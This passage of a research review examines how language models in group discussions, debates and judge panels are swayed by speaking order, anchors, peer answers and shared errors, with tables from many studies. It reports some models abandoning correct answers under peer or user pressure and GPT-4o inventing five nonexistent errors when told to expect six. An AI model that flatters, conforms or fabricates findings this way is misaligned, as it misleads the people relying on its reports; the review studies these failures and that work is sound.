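| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, logic | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 74.0% | 65.2% | 74.8% | 89.6% |

Placing correct answers last raised accuracy by more than 20 points for some small models. It made less difference on the mathematics problems, where the largest gain was 6.6 points. It made no difference for Qwen-Plus on the logic puzzles, which it already got right 94% of the time.

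Nobody could use this arrangement in practice, because it requires the answer key. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a version that uses agreement as a proxy for correctness. Before each round of revision, the program counts how many copies gave each answer and sorts the list so that the answers with the most support come last. If five copies answer B, three answer D and two answer A, every copy reads the two As first, then the three Ds, then the five Bs. The method leaves the prompts unchanged.

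The new order usually added between one and four points to the score of a fixed-order discussion, and at most 9.6. Its largest gains partly recovered accuracy that fixed-order discussion had lost. On logic puzzles, fixed-order discussion had reduced the small DeepSeek model's accuracy by nearly 11 points compared with a plain vote. The new order recovered most of that loss, but a plain vote still did slightly better. For GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, discussion in the new order beat the vote by almost seven points.

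The method puts the answer with the most support in the most influential position. This helps when most copies are right and should do harm when most are wrong. Repeated revision had a similar effect in Yang and Grenier's model of human groups. The gain tended to grow with group size. For the small DeepSeek model on geometry, it was 1.6 points with three copies and 9.6 with ten.

### The same eighty answers in two orders

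Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how strongly the last position can influence a model's answer. They had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each of three logic puzzles 400 times and kept 40 right and 40 wrong answers per puzzle. They then gave the model lists of these answers and recorded how often it got the puzzle right, with 50 runs for each list.

| Puzzle | 40 right, then 40 wrong | 40 wrong, then 40 right | 40 right, then 10 wrong |
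|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of cars | 0% | 94% | 50% |
| Prices of fruit | 4% | 100% | 52% |
| Books on a shelf | 2% | 78% | 20% |

The first two columns contain the same 80 answers. In the last column, ten wrong answers at the end could cancel much of the effect of the 40 right ones before them, so the model was not counting votes.

Alternating right and wrong answers did not give a neutral result either. In the puzzle about cars, the model was right 94% of the time after reading a right answer, a wrong one and then another right one. When the researchers added another wrong answer, accuracy fell to 4%. The swings became smaller as the list grew, but with all 80 answers alternating, accuracy still ranged from 14% to 56% across the three puzzles.

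Three puzzles and one small model are a narrow basis for a general claim, though an even smaller Qwen model showed the same tendency. The large experiment with ten copies is better evidence that the last position helps in ordinary discussions, but the effect there was smaller.

### How both results can be true

A preference for the last answer read can itself produce an advantage for the first speaker.

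Three hypothetical models each read the earlier answers, then copy the most recent one 80% of the time and otherwise give their own. If one of them receives a list of finished, independent answers, it copies the last one 80% of the time, and the first has no effect on its response.

When the three models speak in turn, the first gives its own answer, the second copies the first 80% of the time, and the third copies the second 80% of the time. Because the second is often repeating the first, the third speaker's answer comes from the first speaker 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), from the second 16% of the time, and from itself 20% of the time. Averaged over the three answers, the first speaker is the source of 81%, the second of 12% and the third of 7%, even though each model is influenced only by the latest answer.

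In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, every copy wrote an answer before seeing the list of answers, so the last answer on the list was as independent as the first. In Xu and colleagues' discussions, only the first model to speak answered independently. By the time the third model spoke, the latest message it had read had already been influenced by the first.

The habit of favouring the latest message is an assumption in this example. The models that Xu and colleagues used may instead have followed the majority or found the first explanation convincing. Shuffling the messages from a finished first round before asking for the next reply would show whether these models also favour the latest one. Shuffling could remove the effect of the order in which the messages are listed, but not the influence that the first speaker has already had on the other messages.

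### Moral dilemmas without an agreed answer

Many questions that people might give to a group of models have no answer key, unlike reasoning tests, so speaking order can affect the verdict without anyone being able to call it an error. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They chose the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to pick one of five verdicts, such as "the writer is at fault", "the writer is not at fault" or "nobody is at fault". The models discussed each post for up to four rounds and stopped as soon as they agreed.

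In one version, two models answered in parallel, saw each other's verdict and reasons, and answered again.

| Pair | Agreed at once | First model changed its verdict | Second model changed its verdict | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 28.2% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |

GPT almost never moved. It changed its verdict in six of its 1,000 discussions with Gemini.

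When the models took turns, nearly 90% of discussions ended in agreement after one round if Claude spoke first and GPT second, but only about 40% did if GPT spoke first. In the parallel discussions, the two models agreed on 66% of posts before either had seen the other's verdict. Compared with that baseline, GPT seems to have adopted Claude's verdict in roughly 70% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. Claude agreed with GPT less often after reading GPT's verdict than without reading it.

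With only two models there is no majority to defer to, so these discussions avoid the problem with the weak copies. They show that speaking first can be a large advantage even with a single listener. But the advantage depends on which model is listening, since speaking first helped Claude in discussions with GPT, while there is little evidence that it helped GPT in discussions with Claude.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the discussions to separate a model's tendency to repeat its own previous verdict from its tendency to adopt verdicts that others had just given in the same round. For GPT, each such verdict from another model multiplied the odds of GPT giving the same verdict by 9.2, so a verdict it would otherwise choose 20% of the time would rise to about 70%. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.0, meaning no effect, for Claude. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which they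 tested separately, it was about 0.5, so that model tended to avoid the verdict it had just read.

Of the three main models, GPT also had the strongest tendency to repeat its own earlier verdicts, which multiplied the odds by 8.3, compared with 4.4 for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. This is consistent with the effect of speaking order on GPT. In parallel discussion, it had already given a verdict before it saw another model's, and it stuck to it. When it spoke second, it had no earlier verdict to stick to. Asking for independent first answers, which protects human groups against a few unlucky early votes, would keep GPT's own view in the discussion but would also make GPT very hard to persuade afterwards.

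The speaking order affected which verdicts the groups reached. GPT is the most lenient of the three models. In parallel discussions with Claude, GPT's initial verdict was "not at fault" for 78.8% of posts, compared with 55.6% for Claude. In three-way discussions where GPT spoke first and Claude last, the group reached that verdict on more than 70% of posts. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second instead.

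The researchers ran each discussion only once, with some randomness in the models' output. When they asked each model about the posts again, individually, GPT repeated its first verdict from the parallel discussions about 86% of the time, Claude 71–78% and Gemini only about 54%. Gemini may have changed its verdicts so readily in discussion partly because they were unstable to begin with. But a difference of 50 points over 1,000 posts is far too large to be due to chance.

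Taking turns made the models' agreement less informative. Nearly all the three-way discussions in sequence ended in agreement, and those that Claude opened usually reached it in the first round. A supervisor who counted three matching verdicts as three separate opinions would often be mistaken, because two of the models were endorsing the other one's verdict. The experiment can't show that taking turns made the models' judgement worse, because nobody knows the right verdicts.

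Prompts could change how readily models agreed, at least in parallel discussions. When the instructions gave agreement the same importance as correctness, GPT and Gemini failed to agree on 7.3% of posts instead of 17.4%. When the goal was to convince the other side, they failed to agree on 23.9%. GPT was still the least likely to change its verdict under the more balanced instructions.

### Early differences that faded

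The first speaker's advantage, if there is one, may not last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had three agents discuss abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. All three ran on Llama 3.2, a small open model. One played a Republican, one a Democrat and one an American with no stated party. They gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and made closing remarks. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated the attitude in each contribution from 1 to 7.

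The researchers tried all six speaking orders. Order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes in the debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents started out further to the right when the Republican opened and further to the left when the Democrat opened. By the closing remarks, attitudes were much the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. Bandaru and colleagues report significance tests for this comparison but not how many points attitudes moved, so the early effect could be small.

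In Xu and colleagues' discussion of the key, by contrast, the wrong answer survived all four rounds. One difference is that the political agents were playing characters, and the prompt kept restating the Republican's views, whatever the Democrat had said first. In the discussion of the key, nothing reintroduced the strong model's own answer after the model failed to mention it. The political discussion also ran for ten rounds, which allowed more time for any early influence to fade.

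The closing remarks may themselves have changed the agents' attitudes. In another comparison, Bandaru and colleagues replaced the announced closing statement with one more ordinary round. The neutral agent moved 43% of the way back from its average mid-debate attitude to its opening one with the announcement, and 31% without it. When the end was announced, the Republican agent moved sharply away from its opening attitude, usually towards the Democrat's. Part of the apparent fading of the order effect could therefore come from a prompt that moves every agent towards positions the model already favours. Attitudes in the last ordinary round would better show whether the order still mattered.

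Because of the early effect, the researchers had the neutral agent open all their later debates. This was a reasonable precaution, though the neutral agent's own views were closer to the Democrat's.

### Arguments that end when somebody gives in

A third kind of discussion has two debaters and no judge. They try to persuade each other until they agree. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, simulated thousands of these debates on subjects such as free museums, gambling and the voting age. To study how incivility affects an argument, they instructed one side in some debates to be mildly, moderately or heavily abusive. The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, produced too few heavily abusive debates to include.

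| Model | Debates | Opener won when arguing for | Opener won when arguing against | Abusive side won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 691 | 68.7% | 67.7% | 60–61% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3,986 | 66.3% | 66.4% | 61–64% |
| Mistral 24B | 4,000 | 57.8% | 62.3% | 74–75% |

The model that opened the debate won more than half the time on either side of the motion, so an easier side can't explain the advantage, though it might in Carro and colleagues' debates. For the two larger models, opening the debate helped slightly more than being abusive. Abuse also made the debates longer. GPT-OSS needed 7.7 contributions on average to reach agreement in civil debates and 13.4 in heavily abusive ones, and Mistral's average rose from 8.3 to 20.1.

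Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the first argument acts as an anchor, and that training on human approval makes models too willing to agree. A simpler explanation may be that the second debater is the first to hear any given number of opposing arguments. If both debaters would give in after hearing, say, four, the second gives in first and the opener wins every time, even though neither gives the first argument any special weight. Civil debates between GPT-OSS agents mostly ended after about six to ten contributions, which is regular enough for this to matter. Asking both debaters for their private opinion after each has heard the same number of opposing arguments would separate the two explanations.

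This also removes any apparent conflict with the finding that second debaters did better before a judge. A final reply that nobody answers can sway a judge, but the last contribution to a group discussion may be a concession.

Speaking first was not an advantage in a task where models could succeed without making the other side give in. *CalBench* (2026) has models negotiate meeting times while trying to keep their calendars private. Each meeting has a cost to each participant. Models that spoke first averaged 1.84 above their cost under the best possible schedule, and the others averaged 1.86, a difference well within chance. Speaking first mainly affected privacy. The first speaker has to propose times or rule them out before it has seen how much the others will reveal.

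## How models respond to earlier answers and vote counts

In a group discussion, a model reads other models' answers, their reasons and how many of them agree, all at the same time. Experimenters can separate these influences by writing the earlier answer themselves and showing it to a single model. The simplest such test resembles Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, except that the number appears in the prompt.

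### Numbers in the prompt

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested five models, one of them at two settings, on 50 factual questions with numerical answers. Before some questions, the prompt included an anchor, a number equal to either one and a half times the true value or two thirds of it. Some of these prompts attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and others to a reliable source.

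Jhang's anchoring index divides the difference between the logarithms of a model's two estimates by the difference between the logarithms of the two anchors. Suppose a tower is 300 metres tall, so the anchors are 450 and 200. A model that answers 300 both times has an index of 0, and a model that repeats each anchor has an index of 1. Answers of 330 and 270 give an index of about 0.25.

The random numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which had an anchoring index of 0.04. But the index was 0.95 for the small open model Qwen3-8B, which nearly repeated whatever number it was given. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

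A low anchoring index may only mean that the model knew the answer and had no reason to move towards either anchor. A preliminary test suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew too many of the answers for a strict test of anchoring. To separate knowledge from resistance to anchoring, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked gpt-oss-120b about both real facts and invented commodities. The index was zero for the facts and close to one for the invented commodities, compared with about 0.49 for people in earlier research. Bose points out that relying on the anchor may be rational when it is the only clue available.

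A model's confidence, as well as its knowledge, may affect how much an anchor moves it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence moved towards anchors even when their own answers were accurate, while models that were confident but wrong could resist them.

Anchoring could affect a model that checks other models' work. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages containing three to seven language errors. Some prompts overstated the number of errors in a passage by two, and others understated it by two. The two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when the number in the prompt was four higher. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more, but they reported too few errors whatever the prompt, so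 they weren't necessarily better at resisting the anchor.

GPT-4o found only one of the four errors in a passage, "theirselves", when it wasn't told how many to expect. When told to find six, it reported that error again and invented five others, including four spaces that weren't in the text. In a follow-up with 83 passages, telling models the true number of errors improved their scores for counting errors by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their scores for correcting them by only 0.04.

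Yang's prompts presented the number as a fact, so the models may have been following instructions instead of misjudging the text. Either way, a supervisor who mentions how many errors she expects learns little from the number the model then reports.

### First offers in a negotiation

An opening offer in a negotiation can also act as an anchor. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over 161 items from Craigslist advertisements. In some negotiations, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. In one case, the seller of an apartment had a target of $2,550 and the buyer had a target of $1,530. They settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when it opened at $2,750.

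Across four models that each bargained with a copy of themselves, the higher opening raised the final price by an average of 26% to 44% of the gap between the two target prices. But some of this increase may come from ordinary bargaining. If both sides concede at the same rate, they meet halfway between their opening offers, so adding $200 to the first offer adds $100 to the price even if neither side changes its view of the apartment's value. The instruction may also have made sellers bargain harder later on.

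Takenami and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how much the higher opening raised the price, as a share of the gap between the targets. The closest comparison is between QwQ and Qwen2.5, because QwQ is based on Qwen2.5.

| Buyer | Reasoning model? | Price increase, buyer not warned | Price increase, buyer warned about the tactic |
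|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 27% | 22% |
| o1 | Yes | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | No | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ | Yes | 18% | 0% |

QwQ resisted better than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning, while o1 resisted better than GPT-4o only when warned. Other experiments have also had mixed results. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced anchoring more than any other remedy it tested but did not eliminate it. Jhang cites work by Lou and Sun (2026) in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor. Reasoning probably helps, though reasoning models may also do better on factual questions because they have more relevant knowledge.

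Who makes the first offer in a negotiation can also affect the price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer went first than when the seller did.

### Answers with and without a speaker

Psychologists usually study conformity with methods based on Solomon Asch's experiments. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several confederates had all given the same wrong answer. People gave that answer about a third of the time, even though the right one was obvious.

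Bose repeated this experiment in text with three open models and five scripted confederates. When the prompt described an ordinary group task, the models almost never followed the wrong majority. When it described a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120b followed the majority 83% of the time, while the two Llama models still almost never did. In some replies, gpt-oss-120b stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer. It may have been reproducing the result associated with the experiment. Some of the conformity reported in models could therefore come from prompts that reveal what the experimenter is looking for.

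Models are easier to sway on harder questions, but not necessarily for social reasons. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), one wrong answer changed a model's answer 51.3% of the time when it came from a named speaker and 91.6% of the time when it had no speaker. When the wrong answer was repeated six times, the figures were 62.7% with different speakers and 74.7% with no speaker. A test without the no-speaker condition would have counted all of these changes as conformity to other people or models.

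The number of peers may also matter less than what they say. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models readily moved to answers close to their own but hardly ever to distant ones, and that ten peers often had no more influence than five. Giving ten peers no more weight than five would be sensible if they were copies of one model, but not if they were independent.

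### How much weight models give to others' choices

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measures how models weigh their own evidence against other people's choices. It adapts the urn games that economists use to study information cascades and tests nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the legal version, a model played a defence lawyer who had to predict whether a case would end in acquittal or conviction. Both outcomes were equally likely at the start. The model received one clue, such as a lack of direct evidence, and the opinions of one to three advisers. The clue and each adviser were right 55% of the time. Each source was right 66.7% of the time in the medical version and 70% of the time in the investment version. Some advisers were described as human and others as AI.

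The benchmark is Bayes' rule, under which independent pieces of evidence add up when odds are expressed as logarithms. A source that is right 55% of the time contributes the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.20, and one that is right 70% of the time contributes about 0.85. The researchers estimated the weight that models applied to each source. A weight of one is correct, a higher weight means the model gave the evidence too much influence, and a lower weight means it gave too little.

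| Task | Reliability of each source | Weight on own clue | Weight on human advisers | Weight on AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the legal task, the models gave the advisers nearly twice as much weight as their own clue. In the other two tasks, they gave too little weight to all the evidence. In the investment task, they also gave more weight to their own clue than to the advisers, as people tend to do in urn games.

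The legal weights look large partly because the evidence is weak. If the clue points to acquittal and one adviser says conviction, the two cancel out and the probability of conviction should be 50%, but the estimated weights give about 54%. If three advisers say conviction, it should be 60%, but the weights give 68%. In the medical task, the same three-to-one split should give 80%, but the weights give 73%. The models gave too much weight to the weak legal evidence and too little to the stronger medical evidence.

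Small errors in confidence can still change choices. When the clue and the advice cancelled each other out, the models followed their own clue in 40% of legal cases, 54% of medical cases and 61% of investment cases. If models follow one opposing verdict this readily, a cascade could begin after a single verdict instead of two. But the experiment didn't test whether models would notice that some advisers had copied others, because its benchmark treats the advisers' opinions as independent.

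The paper attributes the high legal weights to uncertainty, and compares this to how people give in to social pressure when they are unsure. But each level of reliability appeared in only one scenario, so the models may instead give more weight to legal experts than to investment analysts, or little weight to a lack of direct evidence. Testing all three levels of reliability in each scenario would settle this. The weights were nearly identical for human and AI advisers, so the label made almost no difference, but this doesn't show whether anything like social pressure was involved.

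### Telling conformity from ordinary revision

A model that changes its answer after seeing other answers might have changed it anyway, either because it was asked to reconsider or because its output is partly random. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o separately answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions. They focused on the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 first answers. They ran three separate tests from each first answer. In one, the copy reconsidered its answer alone. In another, it also saw the other four copies' answers, and in the last, it saw their answers and reasons. Hao and colleagues count a change as "strict conformity" only if the copy kept its answer when reconsidering alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw the peers' answers.

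| Response | Cases | Share of all cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18.5% | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only when given reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

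The copies changed 46.9% of their answers after seeing their peers' answers. In more than half of these cases, the copy also changed its answer when reconsidering alone, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the peers' influence. Among the 3,277 answers that copies kept when reconsidering alone, the strict conformity rate was 29.3%.

Even this separation is imperfect, because each copy reconsidered only once. A copy that kept its answer by luck might have changed it on a second try without any peers. On a harder set of questions, two runs of the same prompt gave different answers 22.4% of the time. Wording also mattered, since a copy shown its earlier answer changed it 8.8% of the time when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

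Other models behaved differently. On the main set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it also saw its peers' answers, possibly because they confirmed some of the answers it would otherwise have abandoned.

Strict conformity did little harm overall, as the table shows, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the peers' answers. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and wrote the four peers' answers themselves. With no correct peers, the model answered correctly 5.6% of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. In the original groups, half the copies that had kept a wrong answer when alone had no correct peer, and only 11.3% had a majority of correct peers.

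Qu and colleagues (2026), cited in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), found that models were easier to mislead than to correct. But this can depend on how a challenge is worded. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a Claude Haiku model gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when a user expressed a fairly confident opinion, but gave up wrong answers more readily when the user merely expressed doubt. Measuring how often models change their answers is therefore not enough to tell whether the changes help.

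Improving individual answers also does not always improve the group's verdict. On questions where the copies in Hao and colleagues' study disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' reasons. Yet across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Reading the reasons corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. It also used 57% more text than reconsidering alone.

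The order of the peers' answers made little difference in this experiment. Shuffling the list lowered the rate of strict conformity on the harder questions from 29.2% to 27.2%. Zhang and colleagues' small models reacted very strongly to whatever came last, but those models read full solutions, while strict conformity was measured with lists of bare answers.

### The original Music Lab

Influence cannot build up in any of these experiments because the experimenter controls what each model sees. In a larger population, every choice can become part of what later members see. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied this process in people in 2006 with the Music Lab, an online market of 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download as many songs as they liked.

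Salganik and colleagues put each participant in one of nine "worlds" with the same songs. In the independent world, participants couldn't see what others had downloaded. In the other eight, they saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should do well in every world, so differences between worlds would show how much success depended on chance early choices.

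The first of two experiments showed participants the download counts but arranged the songs randomly in a grid. The second listed the songs in order of popularity. In both, the download counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, and the effect was stronger with the ranked list. Some songs became hits in one group of participants but not in another. In later analyses, the better-liked songs tended to regain popularity as more people made choices.

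### Thirteen models in parallel worlds

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 models and 48 new songs, presented only as titles and lyrics. Each agent was a fresh run of a model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Each recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw.

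Every model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In eight of the influence worlds, agents saw the recommendation counts but the titles were in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the most recommended songs also came first (strong influence). Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of the counts from the additional effect of ranking. A song's "intrinsic appeal" is its share of recommendations in the same model's independent world, so it measures that model's preferences rather than the song's quality.

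The main measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the songs' shares of recommendations in an influence world with their shares in the independent world, and is zero when they match. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

These ratios make the difference in choices look larger than it is, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in shares. Suppose two songs would each get half the recommendations when choices are independent. If influence changes the split to 60–40, the divergence is about 0.02. A 70–30 split is twice the shift but has about four times the divergence, and an 80–20 split is three times the shift but has more than nine times the divergence.

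Another measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same kind of influence. Without influence, it was close to zero for every model. With influence, models without extended reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. On average, reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people, but three of the five were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

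### How far the first 30 agents set the outcome

Hashemi and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting which songs would be popular. One used the choices of the first 30 agents in a world to predict what later agents would recommend, and the other used the songs' intrinsic appeal. A correlation of one means a perfect prediction, and zero means no linear relationship.

| Population | Influence | Correlation with first 30 agents' choices | Correlation with intrinsic appeal |
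|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| People | Strong | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models, average | Weak | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning models, average | Strong | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models, average | Weak | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Other models, average | Strong | 0.93 | 0.34 |

Early choices predicted later popularity better than intrinsic appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. For people, this was true only when the songs were ranked. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Under strong influence, the choices of its first 30 agents predicted later popularity almost perfectly (0.998), while intrinsic appeal barely predicted it (0.118).

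Later agents' choices can correlate highly with early ones even without copying, because copies of one model tend to choose the same songs. Thirty of them may therefore represent the whole population well even if none can see the counts. This could explain part of the difference from people, whose tastes were more varied, but it can't explain Gemma's result, because the later agents there followed early choices that had little to do with what the model chose independently.

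The two-stage task helps early leads last. An agent can choose only four of 48 titles to read, and it can recommend only those songs. If agents use the counts to decide what to read, a good song with no early recommendations may never be read later. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced both divergence and unpredictability, but the main pattern remained.

### Whether the herd corrects itself

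A population could recover from a bad start. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared how well each half matched intrinsic appeal. Human choices matched it better in the later half in 15 of 16 influence worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

The models showed no such consistent tendency. Some worlds moved towards intrinsic appeal and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Each world had only 720 agents, so a longer run might still have corrected itself. But a supervisor who counted recommendations at that point could not assume that later ones had corrected early mistakes.

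More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between scores on a general intelligence index and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B showed more than eight times that level. Reasoning models also had higher index scores on average, so the data can't separate the benefit of reasoning from other improvements. Populations of less susceptible models did not always correct themselves.

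The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. The human participants listened to as much music as they chose and downloaded songs for themselves, while the models read the lyrics of exactly four songs and decided whether to recommend them to others. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and the models saw them in a list. People also strongly favoured songs near the top of a randomly ordered list, which most of the models did not, so some of the human herding under strong influence may reflect position instead of popularity. Researchers would have to give people the same lyrics and choices to find out how much they differ from the models.

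## Protocol designs against order effects and what tests of them found

The early recommendations in the song experiment spread because later agents could see them. A protocol can prevent this by having every model answer before it sees any other answer, so that neither speaking order nor early votes influence the first answers. A program sends the question to each model separately, stores the replies, and only then counts them or passes them on. This adds no model calls if the first answers are also the final vote, and one round of calls if a discussion follows. Experiments on human groups suggest that this protects against a few unlucky early votes, but models often make the same mistakes even when they answer separately.

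### Separate answers, shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies, so a group's errors don't become more independent when its models improve.

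Shared mistakes limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Some of these "errors" may occur because the models share one reading of sentences that people interpret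 in different ways, so the true shortfall could be smaller.

Kohli's measure is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. It equals k / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, it comes to 2.18. The first five judges account for 1.96 of that, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6.

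Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used the same formula for models that chose the better of two answers. These are their results on 400 pairs:

| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent judges | Average judge right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
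| The six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 6 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent panel but not the most accurate one, because the weak models were often wrong. On a second dataset, where the strong models were only slightly better than the weak ones, the mixed panel had the most accurate majority vote.

Adding copies of the same model to a panel of judges helps very little. Hossain and colleagues trained one judge twice, changing only the random seed, and found that the second version added only as much to a panel as 0.11 of a judge. A second run of the identical model would probably add even less.

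Some of these shared errors could be order effects. If every judge reads a pair in the same order and most of them lean towards the second answer, they will make the same mistakes. Giving each judge its own random order would prevent this without requiring extra judgments.

Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose five models are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If they all give the same answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest, the majority is right only 76.8% of the time. Having the models give their first answers before seeing each other's would not recover that loss, but it would prevent speaking order from adding to it.

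### Simultaneous, random and reversed turns

Simultaneous turns apply the same idea to every round by holding back each round's messages until all of them are in. This takes the same number of calls, and they can run in parallel. But models can't respond to a mistake until the next round, and reading order still matters from then on.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compared the two kinds of turn. Three models estimated how world events would affect US inflation, in two rounds. In one version they spoke in turn and saw only what others had said in the current round. In another they saw only what had been said in the previous round. Across 100 matched runs, the two versions did not differ significantly in the models' tendency to converge or in how often they explicitly agreed or disagreed with one another. The experiment did not measure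 accuracy, and Zargari Marandi shuffled the speaking order in both versions, so it can't show how much harm a fixed order does.

Shuffling is the easiest remedy for a fixed order, but in both discussion and judging it makes the procedure fair only on average and doesn't correct individual verdicts. With the 25 bridge tests described earlier, the group has a 15% chance of error if the order is random, whereas an organiser who chose the order could guarantee an error.

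Running the whole discussion in both orders takes twice the computation but identifies questions on which the verdicts conflict. The share of such questions sets a minimum for the error rate, as in the debates about inspection reports, and the developer can send these questions to a person. Verdicts that agree may still be wrong, particularly if the models share a mistake.

### Hiding who wrote which answer

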